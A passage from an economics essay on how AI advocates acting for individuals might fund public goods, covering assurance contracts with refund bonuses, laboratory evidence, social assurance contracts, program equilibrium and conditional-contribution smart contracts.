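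In this model anyone can block the project by refusing, so someone who refuses gets nothing. In the filter example, by contrast, a household that doesn't join may still breathe air that the others have paid to clean. The veto does little to make people more willing to pay, because an advocate can sign the agreement and still report a low value. If people could also benefit without signing, a voluntary scheme would have to overcome both low reports and refusals to join.

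Lehrer and Neeman connect their version of the result to the oil-field agreements mentioned earlier. As late as 1975, more than a century after the first American oil discovery, up to 60% of Oklahoma's fields and 80% of Texas's were not fully under such agreements, although these were generally considered efficient. Lehrer and Neeman cite case studies in which large numbers and uncertainty about costs and benefits slowed such reforms.

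### Cheap goods, shared opinions and exclusion

The result depends on the cost rising with the number of people. *Public-Good Provision with Many Participants* (Hellwig, 2003) instead keeps the cost fixed as the group grows. If there is also a limit to how much of the good is worth having, the best voluntary scheme comes close to full efficiency. Xi and Xie find the same when the cost rises slightly more slowly than √n. Their mechanism requires little more information about people's values than the average.

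These exceptions are real, but they apply only to extremely cheap goods. If the same 10,000 people want the project to go ahead 98% of the time, a voluntary scheme can collect only about $3 for a good worth about $5,000. With a million people, it can collect about $31 for a good worth about $500,000.

The calculation also assumes that some people may have no use for the good. If the group knew that everyone valued it at 25 cents or more, it could charge everyone 25 cents and the problem would disappear.

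Another way out is to use each person's value as evidence about other people's. *Pollution Claim Settlements under Correlated Information* (Pesendorfer, 1998) gives the example of factories that emit chlorofluorocarbons. When scientists found that these gases damage the ozone layer, many people probably began to object to the factories at the same time, so their values would be correlated.

A group can use the correlation between people's values to make lying expensive. In another of Neeman's examples, each of two people expects the other to share her own value two times out of three. The group could require anyone who reports a low value to accept a bet that she wins $10 if the other person also reports a low value and loses $20 if not. Someone whose value really is low breaks even on average. Someone who only pretends loses $10 on average, because she expects the other person's value to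 be high.

Pesendorfer shows that with correlated values, a large group can decide efficiently whether to let a polluting plant operate. But the payments in his mechanism are strange. In the simplest case, residents harmed by the pollution receive compensation only if every resident reports being harmed. People would accept this only if they minded risk very little.

Neeman's more basic objection is that such bets work only if a person's beliefs about others reveal her own value. Someone may have no use for a park and still know that her neighbours love parks. She would lose the bet as often as a liar would, so she would refuse it. Neeman proves that once people with the same beliefs can have different values, the chance of providing the good goes to zero again as the group grows. This may be a particular problem for AI advocates, because if they all forecast public opinion from the same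 data, their beliefs will reveal very little about their own principals.

Exclusion is a more practical solution. *Efficient Mechanisms for Public Goods with Use Exclusions* (Norman, 2002) studies club goods such as databases and digital recordings. In a large group, a fixed fee is close to the best possible arrangement. An advocate only has to say whether its principal will pay the fee, so it gains nothing by lying.

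Suppose a digital archive costs $2,000 to run and the same 10,000 people might use it. A fee of 28 cents would attract about 7,200 of them and cover the cost. Excluding the other 2,800, who could be let in at no extra cost, would waste about 13% of the possible gain. That is still much better than relying on contributions, since the same people would give only $23 to a good open to everyone. But if the archive cost more than $2,500, no single fee would cover it. An open archive must either cost very little relative to its readership or charge only some users, such as companies whose AI crawlers copy it.

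No one can be excluded from a stable climate, and the cost of cutting emissions probably rises roughly with population, because more people means more emissions to cut. A voluntary fund financed by billions of personal advocates would therefore face something close to the Mailath-Postlewaite problem. But there are only about 200 governments, and outsiders can estimate much of what climate change will cost each country. When governments bargain, private information is probably a smaller obstacle than the option of staying out.

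### Krier's bargaining club

Krier's 10,000 residents have a reason to exaggerate because they are sellers rather than buyers. *Property Rights and Efficiency of Voluntary Bargaining under Asymmetric Information* (Neeman, 1999) describes almost the same case, with a factory and a town of n residents. The residents understate the harm to pay less if the firm has the right to pollute, but overstate it to receive more if each resident has the right to clean air. Neeman cites a 1989 result by Rob that with many residents, overstated claims prevent production because the firm can't compensate everyone and still make a profit.

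Krier proposes a bargaining club as the remedy. In his example, homeowners negotiate with a developer, and each privately enters the least she would accept. Software turns these figures into one take-it-or-leave-it offer, and if the developer accepts, every member receives the same clearing price. Krier argues that each member then does best by answering honestly, since overstating might prevent the deal and wouldn't increase her own payment.

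Suppose three homeowners would accept at least $10,000, $20,000 and $60,000, and the developer would pay up to $120,000 in total. The deal is worth making because the three minimums add up to $90,000. But if all three must get the same price, the third owner's minimum raises the total to $180,000, which is more than the developer would pay. The most the developer would pay each owner is $40,000, which the third owner would refuse.

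If the developer would pay $240,000, a price of $60,000 each would work. But the third owner's report sets that price, so she could report $80,000 and receive $80,000. Krier's argument holds only if a member's own report can't affect the price. In an ordinary market, a seller who asks too much doesn't sell, and the others trade without her, but the club can't leave her out because the developer needs everyone's consent.

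The same difficulty applies to the 10,000 residents. Suppose pollution costs each of them between $0 and $1, spread evenly over that range, and the factory would gain 75 cents per resident. By the mirror image of the earlier calculation, voluntary bargaining again succeeds less than 1% of the time. However, if the factory would gain more than $1 per resident, it could pay everyone $1 and go ahead. Krier's coalition can therefore work for projects that are worth far more than the harm they do, but is likely to fail when the margin is smaller.

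Krier anticipates some of this. He suggests that people who repeatedly demand too much should lose voting weight or pay a regular tax on the price they claim, and that a coalition that vetoes a project should compensate those who lose out as a result. These measures would discourage exaggeration, but they would also penalize refusal, even by a resident whom the project would really harm, so the club would no longer be fully voluntary.

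Neeman suggests that some weakening of this kind may be worthwhile. He considers a rule that lets the firm produce up to a certain level without permission and lets each resident veto anything above it. A resident may then end up paying for less pollution or selling her consent to more, so she has less reason to lie in either direction. With a suitable level, voluntary bargaining can be efficient. Where it can't, Neeman finds that only a small degree of coercion is necessary. The right level depends on what people's values are likely to be, but a range of levels will work, so legislators wouldn't have to know this exactly.

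### Proving what a principal wants

Krier also suggests that advocates could use zero-knowledge proofs to combine people's preferences without exposing personal data. These proofs are a cryptographic method of showing that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Privacy alone doesn't remove the incentive to understate, since Ana still saves money by having her advocate report $21 even if nobody else sees the figure.

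Proofs would help more if they showed that a report matched the advocate's records. An auditor who could inspect the advocate might be able to check this too. Ana's advocate could then no longer report $21 if it had estimated that the lamp was worth $50 to her. But Ana could still mislead her advocate, for example by telling it that she rarely goes out after dark. Medical records might support a claim about asthma, but it is hard to see what would prove how much someone enjoys a park.

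If advocates could reliably prove how much the good is worth to each person, that would solve this problem. The group of 10,000 could charge each person half of that amount and raise the $2,500. Everyone would gain, and since a refusal would block the project, everyone would have a reason to agree.

A loyal advocate might still withhold the proof, because private information protects its principal. If the company selling the lamp knew all three values, it could charge Ana $50, Ben $45 and Chloe $25 and keep the whole gain. Bierbrauer shows that when the provider of a public good wants to take as much as possible from its users, the users are better off with voluntary participation and their information rents, even though less of the good gets provided. Before proving anything, Ana's advocate should therefore want a guarantee that total charges won't exceed the cost. Even then, if the neighbours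 split the cost in proportion to proven values, proving her $50 value would cost Ana $37.50, so she may prefer to prove nothing.

The group could respond by treating anyone who offers no proof as having the highest possible value. Chloe's advocate would then prove that she values the project at $25 to avoid an excessive bill, and only people with the highest possible value would gain nothing from a proof. But this works only if the group would give up the project when someone neither proves her value nor pays. As with the filter, that threat is hard to believe when the group is large.

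People may agree more easily before they know what they want. An advocate could enrol its principal in a scheme that covers many future projects and requires proof of how much she values each one. In Neeman's example with two people, each would expect to gain 20 cents per project, so a loyal advocate could reasonably accept. But the scheme would also have to hold her to the agreement when she owes 5 cents for something she doesn't want.

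## Assurance contracts and shared infrastructure

People often hesitate to pay for a shared good because they think too few others will. An assurance contract addresses this worry by binding signers only if enough others sign too. Otherwise, everyone gets their money back. Crowdfunding sites such as Kickstarter work this way. Economists call the arrangement a provision-point mechanism, after the funding total at which the project goes ahead.

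Suppose ten residents of a street are considering a wireless network that costs 100 to install and is worth 12 to each of them. Anyone on the street can connect, whether or not they paid. An installer offers a contract under which each resident pays 10, but only if all ten sign. Once nine have signed, the tenth gains 2 by signing and nothing by refusing, so nobody can free-ride. Bagnoli and Lipman showed in 1989 that such contracts can make full funding a Nash equilibrium even if everyone is purely selfish.

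However, a resident who expects even one of the others to refuse has no reason to sign, because her signature won't change anything. The ten residents can sign or refuse in 1,024 combinations. In 1,013 of these, the network fails and no resident could gain by changing only her own choice. Tabarrok (1998), in *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts*, notes that if signing takes a little effort, the only two equilibria left are everyone signing and nobody signing.

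### A bonus for signing

Tabarrok's solution is to pay the signers if the contract fails. Suppose the installer promises each signer a bonus of 1 in that case. A resident then gets 2 by signing if the other nine sign, and 1 if they don't. Refusing gets her nothing either way. Signing is better whatever the others do, which makes it a dominant strategy, so Tabarrok calls this a dominant assurance contract. Since everyone signs, the installer never has to pay the bonus. Tabarrok compares it to deposit insurance, which prevents bank runs by promising payments that the insurer doesn't end up having to make.

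This works because the contract needs all ten signatures. Suppose the local council contributes 10, so that nine signatures are enough:

| Other residents who sign | All ten needed: sign | All ten needed: refuse | Nine needed: sign | Nine needed: refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 12 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 7 or fewer | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

If the other nine sign, the tenth resident now gets 12 by refusing and only 2 by signing. As with the filter, just enough residents sign in equilibrium, here nine, and the other rides free. If they can't agree on who rides free and each signs with the same probability, the network goes ahead about 34% of the time, compared with at most 8% without the bonus.

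Requiring everyone's signature causes a different problem. Suppose one resident values the network at only 8. The network is still worth 116 in total and costs 100, but he would lose 2 by signing, so he refuses. The network doesn't get built, and the installer owes the other nine residents their bonuses. The installer could instead charge him 7 and the others about 10.33, but then every advocate would have a reason to claim that its principal valued the network at 8. Larger groups are more likely to include someone like him. If 1% of people value a project at less than their share of the cost, a group of 100 will include at least one such person about 63% of the time.

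The threat to drop the project must also be believable, as in the earlier example with four people. Here, if one resident refuses, the other nine could each pay 11.11 under a new contract and still gain 0.89. Tabarrok's model has only one round, and he leaves repeated rounds to future research. Advocates that can draft a new contract in seconds would make it harder to believe that any offer is final, so easy bargaining could weaken this kind of contract.

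If the installer can add a password, the network becomes a club good and none of this matters. Tabarrok shows that signing is then the dominant strategy at any threshold. Dominant assurance contracts therefore suit a broadband connection or a toll bridge much better than a network open to everyone.

### How much a large group can raise

Tabarrok also considers the case from the previous section, in which people's values are private and spread evenly between $0 and $1. The organiser does best by requiring signatures from about half the group, and the project goes ahead about half the time. The organiser earns money only because each signer might be pivotal. Tabarrok states that expected profit, ignoring the project's cost, grows in proportion to the number of people.

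*Scaling laws for dominant assurance contracts*, a post on the forum LessWrong, recalculates this and finds that profit grows only with the square root of the number of people. The chance that exactly the required number of people sign is about 8% in a group of 100 and 4% in a group of 400. The post's arithmetic is right. For 10,000 people, the formula gives a profit of about $20, just under the earlier limit of about $23 for any voluntary scheme.

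The bonus doesn't raise this limit. In Tabarrok's formula, expected profit depends on the threshold and on how much a person must value the good before she signs, but not directly on the size of the bonus. A bonus can save a good project that would fail only because everyone expects it to, but it can't make people pay more when their own signature probably won't affect the outcome.

Tabarrok has nevertheless suggested, in Cato Unbound's *Making Markets Work Better* (2017), that private organisers might produce bridges, harbours, ramparts and canals in this way. This is plausible for a harbour that a few shipping companies use or for a toll canal, but less so for a sea wall that protects a whole city.

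### Experiments with refund bonuses

Tabarrok's contract asks everyone for the same amount. *The provision point mechanism with refund bonuses* (Zubrickas 2014) describes a contract that lets people choose how much to pledge and, if the campaign fails, pays them a bonus in proportion to their pledge. The total bonus should be no more than the project's value minus its cost, which is 20 for the wireless network. With a 30% bonus, a resident who pledged slightly less than 10 could make the campaign fail and collect about 3, instead of gaining 2 from the network.

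Cason and Zubrickas (2017) ran the first experiment on this idea in *Enhancing fundraising with refund bonuses*. Everyone pledged at the same time, with bonuses of 25%, 50% or 75%. In groups of ten without bonuses, only 20–30% of projects succeeded. Bonuses could raise this rate, but very high bonuses lowered it, as the theory predicts.

Cason and Zubrickas's next experiment, reported in *Donation-Based Crowdfunding with Refund Bonuses* (2019), was closer to real crowdfunding. It put 120 students into groups of ten. Each project needed 300 experimental dollars (6 real dollars) and was worth between 20 and 100 to each student, who knew only her own value. The students had two minutes to pledge as often as they liked, and everyone could see the running total. When two projects were raising money at once, bonuses increased the success rate from about 30% to 60%. When there was only one project,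 58% succeeded without a bonus, and bonuses made no significant difference. The students apparently needed the bonus mainly when they also had to coordinate on which project to support.

Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas (2021), in *Early refund bonuses increase successful crowdfunding*, used the same set-up with two projects and tested a bonus that applied only to pledges in the first minute. The last column below assumes that the project costs the fundraiser 273, which leaves a markup of about 10%:

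| | Success rate | Average shortfall of failed campaigns | Average bonus paid per campaign | Fundraiser's average return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 43.5% | 86 | 0 | 15.4 |
| 20% bonus at any time | 60.5% | 29 | 21 | 3.1 |
| 20% bonus in the first minute | 67.0% | 50 | 13 | 16.4 |

Both bonuses raised the success rate, though the difference between them wasn't statistically significant. With a bonus available throughout, students tended to wait, and many campaigns were decided in the last few seconds. The early bonus reduced this problem and roughly paid for itself, but the fundraiser's return was not clearly higher than without a bonus.

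These results are encouraging but narrow. The two later experiments overlap, since 80 of the 280 students in the 2021 paper came from the 2019 one. Every project was worth well over its cost, so the experiments don't show whether bonuses would also help fund bad projects. Groups of ten are also too small to test the square-root limit, which matters most in groups of thousands.

Infrastructure often needs land as well as money, and one owner can block a road by refusing to sell. Tabarrok's Marginal Revolution post *Breaking Ground* (2026) describes an experiment on this with Cason and Zubrickas. Owners who agreed to sell received a bonus if too few others agreed, and the bonuses reduced the holdout problem.

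### Campaigns outside the laboratory

Evidence from real campaigns is much weaker. Cason and Zubrickas report that 36% of about 420,000 Kickstarter projects had succeeded by October 2018. Of the failed ones, 84% had raised no more than a fifth of their target. This fits the prediction that campaigns collapse when people expect little support, but it would also happen if most of the failed projects were unattractive. Kickstarter mainly funds creative projects and products, so we can infer little about roads or networks from its success rate. Voluntary contributions have paid for some large public projects, such as the $20 million Ocean Cleanup mission to remove plastic from the sea, but a few examples don't show how often similar campaigns succeed.

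*The Effects of Seed Money and Refunds on Charitable Giving* (List and Lucking-Reiley, 2002) reports a field experiment in which a university sent different fundraising letters to 3,000 households. Promising a refund if the campaign missed its goal increased contributions by about 20%. Announcing that the university already had 67% of the money, instead of 10%, increased them nearly sixfold, so a large early donation helped far more than a promised refund.

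Refund bonuses had even less of a track record. As of 2019, according to Cason and Zubrickas, no crowdfunding platform offered them.

### What advocates would change

Advocates could remove several of the practical obstacles. Many contributions now come from the organiser's social circle, but advocates could find supporters who have never heard of the organiser. They could follow hundreds of campaigns at once, pledge as soon as a campaign opens and put the money in escrow. In the 2021 experiment, campaigns were about 8% more likely to succeed for every ten seconds sooner that they got close enough to their target for one person to complete them. Advocates could also compare offers from rival installers. Tabarrok expects such competition to bring the price of the network down to 10, whereas an installer without competitors could charge almost 12.

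Better coordination might make bonuses unnecessary for small projects, just as bonuses made no difference to students who had only one project to consider. Advocates would also help organisers choose thresholds if they were willing to reveal what the project is worth to their principals. But in a large group, one person's pledge is still unlikely to determine whether the project goes ahead, however quickly her advocate can make it.

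Someone also has to guarantee the bonus. If the installer charges 11 for the wireless network, it earns 10 when everyone signs and loses 9 when one resident refuses, so it needs at least a 47% chance of success to break even. Cason and Zubrickas suggest that a platform could fund bonuses with a surcharge on successful campaigns, and estimate that 6% could be enough. A donor could also provide the money.

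Offering a bonus may attract supporters. Marginal Revolution's *Signaling Quality in Crowdfunding Projects with Refund Bonuses* (2024) points out that ordinary backers can't check a project as thoroughly as a bank can. An organiser who expects to fail has more to lose by promising a bonus, so the promise is some evidence that the project is good. Advocates could do more of the checking, which would make this signal less important.

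But AI advocates could also look for campaigns that are likely to fail, and sign up to collect the bonus. Someone with no use for the wireless network would gain 1 by signing a contract that fails and lose 10 by signing one that succeeds, so signing is worthwhile for her if the chance of failure is above about 91%. Few people would search for such opportunities by hand, but software could do it continuously. Organisers would then have to pay bonuses to people who never wanted the project, or restrict who may sign.

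Assurance contracts also need a natural threshold. Tabarrok limits his argument to goods that come in fixed amounts, or whose best size an organiser can work out. Half a bridge is useless, and in his example a dike must reach six feet to stop a flood. A small cut in air pollution, however, is still worth having. If an organiser set an artificial target for clean air and raised 95% of it, returning the money would waste a chance to do some good. For such goods it may be better to let each person's contribution vary with what others contribute.

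### Publishing names instead of collecting money

A related device collects signatures instead of money. Suppose many employees object to a company policy, but each is afraid to be the first to criticise it. In *Safe Collective Expression with Social Assurance Contracts* (2026), Cashman proposes a letter that stays private until enough people have signed it. The organiser might promise to publish the names together once 200 employees have signed, and to destroy the list if that never happens.

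Cashman illustrates this with five people. One has already signed a public letter. A second will sign if that brings the total to at least two names, a third needs three, and the last two each need five. An open letter stops at three names, because either of the last two would be only the fourth signer. A social assurance contract collects both signatures privately and publishes them together, which brings the total to five. Someone who needs six names can then safely sign the open letter.

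This device avoids much of the trouble with the wireless network because it relies on safety in numbers. Cashman assumes that each new name makes the existing signers safer, or at least no less safe, so a person has more reason to join 200 signers than 20. With the network, by contrast, the tenth person does best by paying nothing once the other nine have paid enough. The letter also doesn't need everyone's signature, and a failed attempt does the signers little harm as long as their names stay secret, so nobody has to fund a bonus.

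Some free riding remains, because employees who never signed also benefit if the company changes its policy. Cashman (2026), in *Conditional Disclosure as a Coordination Device*, assumes that people value having their own name on the statement, so they have a reason to sign rather than free ride. An employee who cares only about the policy might prefer to let 200 colleagues take the risk, and her advocate would advise her to do so. Cashman accepts that the result depends on people being more willing to join when others do, and cites evidence from Hong Kong that people can be less willing to turn out when others do.

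The contract also needs some people who will sign regardless of what others do. In Cashman's model, the benefit of avoiding exposure must outweigh the burden of signing, which matters more when publication is unlikely. The improvement can be modest. In one numerical example, where a higher number means better conditions for speaking out, people sign once conditions reach 0.618 but speak openly only at 0.643.

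The main danger is that signers' names will leak. A crowdfunding site can return money, but nobody can make a signer anonymous again once her employer has seen her name. An employer might set up a fake contract to identify its critics, or plant signers who withdraw their support as soon as the letter appears. Cashman suggests requiring extra signatures to allow for such withdrawals, and using cryptography so that signers don't have to trust any single administrator. Advocates would need similar protection, because an advocate that signs such letters for its principal has a record of the opinions she wants to hide.

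## Agents that make their contribution depend on others

When a public good can vary in size, each person could promise an amount that depends on what the others give. People rarely make such promises themselves, because the terms are complicated and others can't be sure the promises will be kept. An advocate could deposit its principal's money together with a short program that calculates how much of it to release. If nobody can alter the program afterwards, the principal has committed to a rule for contributing rather than a fixed amount.

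*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) points out that a conditional commitment can overcome the prisoner's dilemma, but an unconditional one can't. Suppose two people each get 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one cooperates, she gets 0 and the other gets 3. If one person commits to cooperating whatever happens, the other gets 3 by defecting and only 2 by cooperating. If she commits to cooperating only if the other does, the other gets 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting.

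### Programs that read each other

If both people make promises like this, each promise refers to the other, and it isn't obvious what either person has to do. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz proposed a solution he called program equilibrium. Each player submits a program, which receives the other program's source code and then chooses an action. *Conditional Commitments and Cooperation in Public Goods* (Gürdal, Gürerk and colleagues, 2022) reprints his program for the prisoner's dilemma, which cooperates if the two programs are identical and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, each gets 2. A player who submits anything else gets at most 1, so neither has a reason to switch.

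This check is fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) notes that if one player writes the program in C++ and the other writes it in Python, the two versions defect against each other. Later designs therefore check what the other program will do. One of them, FairBot, cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it, and defects otherwise.

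*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) goes through the argument that two FairBots cooperate rather than wait for each other forever. Let P be the statement that FairBot cooperates with FairBot. If a proof of P exists, FairBot will find it and cooperate, so P will be true. FairBot's logical system can prove this from the code alone. By Löb's theorem from mathematical logic, a system that can prove "if P is provable, then P" can also prove P. So a proof of P exists, and both programs cooperate. Against a program that always defects, FairBot finds no proof of cooperation and defects too.

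*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) discusses a program that needs no proofs. With a small probability, say 5%, it cooperates. Otherwise it runs the other player's program and copies the result. The 5% chance keeps two copies from simulating each other forever, since the chain ends after 20 programs on average. Both copies then cooperate, while a program that always defects would get only 1.1 on average against it. Oesterheld shows that this program and a proof-based FairBot also cooperate with each other, so the two players don't have to agree on a design.

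But public goods usually involve more than two people. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) explains that Oesterheld's type of program may never finish running if it simulates several opponents. With three players, each simulation may start two more, and each of those may start another two.

In 2010, Kalai, Kalai, Lehrer and Samet took a more general approach in which each player submits a commitment device, which chooses an action after checking which device the other player has submitted. Gürdal and colleagues compare this to a client who tells her lawyer to choose a strategy based on the strategy of the other side's lawyer. According to *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025), players may also play the original game without committing. Roughly stated, the resulting "commitment folk theorem" is that two players can sustain any outcome that gives each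 of them at least what she could guarantee herself alone. These outcomes include cooperation, but also mutual defection and, in many games, very lopsided deals, so the theorem shows that advocates could cooperate without showing that they would.

*Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* also objects that players may find it impractical to reveal their source code. An advocate's code might disclose the most its principal would pay. And if the advocate runs on a large language model, inspecting it wouldn't prove much about what it will do. It may be easier for advocates to publish a short rule and keep everything else private.

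### Matching the average

Gudmundsson and Hougaard (2026) study rules of this kind in *Smart contracts and reaction-function games*. A reaction function states what a player will do for each combination of the others' actions. The prisoner's dilemma has only four: always cooperate, always defect, copy the other player, or do the opposite. Each player puts her rule in a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that nobody can change, and deposits the most she might have to pay. A coordinating contract then searches for a set of contributions that fits every rule at once (a fixed point), collects those contributions and returns the rest of the deposits.

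In their public-goods model, each of n players gives a whole number of units from 0 to H, and her payoff is

payoff = λ × total contributions − own contribution

where λ lies between 1/n and 1. The game with 100 people from the first section fits this model, with λ = 0.05 and H = 10, once we add the 10 units that each person starts with.

Gudmundsson and Hougaard ask which rule a player should choose, and set two requirements. Her rule should serve her at least as well as adopting the others' rule would, whatever common rule they follow. For example, she must give 5 when everyone else gives 5. She should also react the same way to any two situations that are equally good for her. How the others split their total doesn't affect her payoff, so she must treat contributions of 0, 5 and 10 like three contributions of 5. If her rule never lowers her contribution when others raise theirs, the two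 requirements force her to match the others' average, and she can choose only whether to round it up or down.

Suppose all 100 advocates match the average contribution and round down. If everyone gives 10, the average is 10 and each advocate gives 10, so this outcome fits all the rules. Everyone giving 4 also fits, and so does everyone giving nothing. The contract picks the outcome with the highest contributions, which everyone prefers, and each person ends with 50.

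If one advocate commits to giving nothing, the other 99 see an average of about 9.9, which they round down to 9. The average then falls to about 8.9, so they give 8, and this continues until nobody gives anything. The contract works through these steps before it moves any money. The free rider ends with 10, but would have had 50 by matching.

If the 99 round up, an average of 9.9 becomes 10 and they keep giving everything. The free rider gets 59.5, the same as if they gave unconditionally. Up to nine people could give nothing without the rest reducing their contributions.

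Thirty free riders in a group of 100 is a realistic number. *What Drives Conditional Cooperation in Public Good Games* reports that Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr classified about a third of their experimental subjects as free riders and about half as people who give more when others do. The table shows what each person ends with when some people give nothing whatever happens and everyone else follows the same rule:

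| Rule | No free riders | 1 free rider | 30 free riders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match the average, rounded down | 50 | everyone 10 | everyone 10 |
| Match the average, rounded up | 50 | free rider 59.5, others 49.5 | free riders 20.5, others 17.5 |
| Give 10 if at least 69 others do | 50 | free rider 59.5, others 49.5 | free riders 45, others 35 |

With 30 free riders, the people who round up reduce their contributions from 10 to 7, then to 5, 4 and finally 3. Those who round down give nothing, although the 70 of them could have had 35 each by ignoring the free riders. The third rule achieves this, but it lets 30 people stop contributing without consequences. It is the best of the three rules if the 30 are really unwilling to pay, but if they are only pretending, rounding down would have made them pay.

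The size of the steps in which people can give also matters. If people could give in hundredths of a unit and rounded up to the next hundredth, someone who gave nothing would reduce the others' contributions to 0.98 each. But she could give 9.02 while the others still gave 10, and end up slightly better off. Rounding up would then let everyone free ride a little instead of letting a few people free ride completely.

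Rounding down has another advantage, which Gudmundsson and Hougaard call safety. Someone who never gives more than the average of the others can't end with less than the 10 units she started with. If she rounded up and only one of the other 99 gave a unit, she would have to give one too and would end with 9.1.

The good outcome still depends on strong assumptions. All players know the payoffs, nobody can revise a rule after seeing the others, and each player judges a set of rules by the outcome she likes best among those that fit the rules. The model also treats having no such outcome as the worst result. Under these assumptions, with four or more players, for any outcome, even one that is terrible for everyone, some set of rules can sustain it. The proof places the players in a circle and gives them rules that depend on their neighbours. Every other outcome then breaks at least two players'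 rules, so no one can reach it by changing only her own. Gudmundsson and Hougaard consider this construction highly artificial, but it shows that binding rules can also lock in a bad outcome.

They also ran a simulation in which 500 rules competed in groups of four, and slightly altered copies of the best performers replaced the worst. All the rules started as pure free riders. After 15 billion games over 100 runs, most resembled the rule of matching the average rounded down, at least when the others contributed a lot. This is some evidence that agents could learn the rule by trial and error, though only for small groups whose contract always picks the highest outcome.

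### Conditional offers in the laboratory

*Conditional vs. Voluntary Contribution Mechanism* (Reischmann, 2015) tested a simpler rule on 195 people, who played in groups of five for 20 rounds. In each round a player could keep 10 points or invest them, which gave 6 points to every member who benefited from the project. In some groups, players could only invest or not. In the others, players could offer to invest if at least a certain number of others did, and the computer chose the largest set of investors that met everyone's conditions.

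In groups where everyone benefited and knew it, 93% of players invested over the last ten rounds when they could make conditional offers, compared with 60% when they could not. In other groups, each player had a 20% chance of getting nothing from the project, and only that player knew the outcome. Among those who did benefit, 81% invested with conditional offers and 53% without. Contributions in these groups collapsed near the end, partly because some players tried to free-ride on an agreement that required their own contributions. Reischmann attributes this to mistakes, which advocates might avoid.

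Conditional offers didn't eliminate free riding. If four players each offer to invest as long as three others do, the fifth can invest nothing and the arrangement is stable. Reischmann counts this outcome as efficient because he leaves out side payments, and without them nobody can persuade the fifth player to join. By the same reasoning, a stable outcome in the game with 100 people could include up to 19 free riders. Each would have at least 50.5 units, more than the 50 she would get if everyone contributed.

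Oechssler, Reischmann and Sofianos (2022), in *The conditional contribution mechanism for repeated public goods*, let people choose how much to give. Each player made two offers of the form "I will give x if the total is at least y". When players knew how much the others valued the good, almost 80% of outcomes were efficient in Reischmann's sense, and contributions were significantly higher than with plain voluntary giving. When players didn't know this, plain giving did equally well. Players are more likely to lack this information in practice, so the result should temper enthusiasm about the earlier experiment.

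Gürdal and colleagues tested an all-or-nothing version in which players could tell a mediator that they would contribute a set amount if everyone else sent the same message, and nothing otherwise. When the message committed people to the full amount, almost all groups used it and cooperation stayed high. When it allowed only inefficient outcomes, fewer people used it and contributions dropped. In a related experiment, *Conditional Commitments and the Voluntary Contributions Mechanism* reports that more than 80% of groups reached the efficient agreement in some periods without being able to talk.

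There is also a little evidence from larger groups. *Solving Dilemma Games with Evolving Conditional Commitments* (Oechssler, 2026) cites an experiment in which a conditional mechanism worked with up to 15 people. Oechssler also helped organise a fundraiser for Ukraine in which people could make conditional pledges, such as €50 if at least 50 people pledged €50 or more. It raised over €60,000, but without a comparison group we can't tell how much the conditions contributed.

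Oechssler's own paper, which he labels "very preliminary", proves that repeated conditional offers eventually lead to an efficient outcome. Each player can repeat her current offer and add a more generous one, so she can suggest an improvement without risking the existing deal. The proof assumes that players are fairly short-sighted and expect others to repeat their last offers. It also allows for some players who don't care about the good, and the rest contribute without them. A patient advocate could exploit this by acting as if its principal were one of those players.

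### Committing first

So far, no advocate could react to another's rule. Suppose instead that one advocate publicly commits to giving nothing before the other 99 choose their rules. If the others match the average contribution, rounded down, and include that zero in the average, every principal ends with 10. If they exclude it, their principals end with 49.5 each and the committed advocate's principal gets 59.5. Advocates that care only about their principals' payoffs will exclude it.

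Other advocates can do the same. Once 79 have committed to zero, only the 21 contributors of the stable contract described earlier remain. If an 80th commits, the last 20 have nothing to gain from contributing and the fund stays empty. The 99 could have prevented this if they had first committed to counting every free rider. Both sides therefore want to commit first, which some writers call a commitment race. Faster software doesn't settle who should win the race, and it makes simultaneous, incompatible commitments more likely.

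*Conditional strategy equilibrium* (2021) traces these ideas to Thomas Schelling, who argued in 1956 that an irreversible commitment can serve as a threat. Suppose the workshop's agent commits to burning tyres unless the household next door pays it $150. The smoke would do $200 of extra damage to the household, and burning the tyres would cost the workshop $20. Without the commitment, the household could ignore the threat, because the workshop would lose money by carrying it out. With the commitment, the household loses less by paying. The household's advocate could protect its principal by committing first never to pay, but if both agents have committed, the workshop burns the tyres. A safe rule in Gudmundsson and Hougaard's sense would exclude the workshop's threat, because the workshop could end up worse off than if it did nothing. However, an extortionist has no reason to choose a safe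 rule, so a law against burning tyres would be more reliable.

Strict rules against free riding can also help extortionists. In the game with 100 people, suppose 99 advocates have irrevocably committed to give 10 units only if everyone does. The last advocate's agreement is then worth 40 units to each of the others, so that advocate could demand nearly that much from each of them. If the others could go ahead without it, its contribution would be worth only half a unit to each.

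### Contributions that nobody can measure

A contract can easily check whether someone has deposited money, but it can't directly check whether a factory has cut its emissions or an AI developer has tested a model properly, so a free rider might report a contribution she never made.

Honest errors can be damaging too. Suppose all 100 people match the average rounded down, but one person's meter always reads a unit too low. When everyone gives 10, her meter shows 9, so she gives 9. The other 99 then see an average of 9.99 and give 9 as well. Her meter now shows 8, and the cycle repeats until contributions reach zero, even though no one is free riding. Rounding up would prevent this collapse, but it would also tolerate deliberate shortfalls.

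Some people will also never register a rule. This has the same effect as committing to zero, but they may simply have no advocate. Suppose 30 people in a group of 100 are absent. If the rule counts them as free riders, nobody gives anything. If it counts only the 70 members, they can keep contributing, but each would again do better by leaving. In the experiment by Dannenberg and colleagues, groups bound by their lowest proposal often came close to the best possible outcome when everyone had to take part.

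### Who enforces the commitments

When the contribution is money, enforcement can be almost automatic. Gudmundsson and Hougaard's contracts hold the full deposit from the start, so nobody has to pursue a member who changes her mind. The commitment is then as secure as the blockchain. But this leaves the members' money idle, and the 100 people would have to lock up 1,000 units between them. Someone who can't spare the deposit can't make the promise, even if she would benefit from the good.

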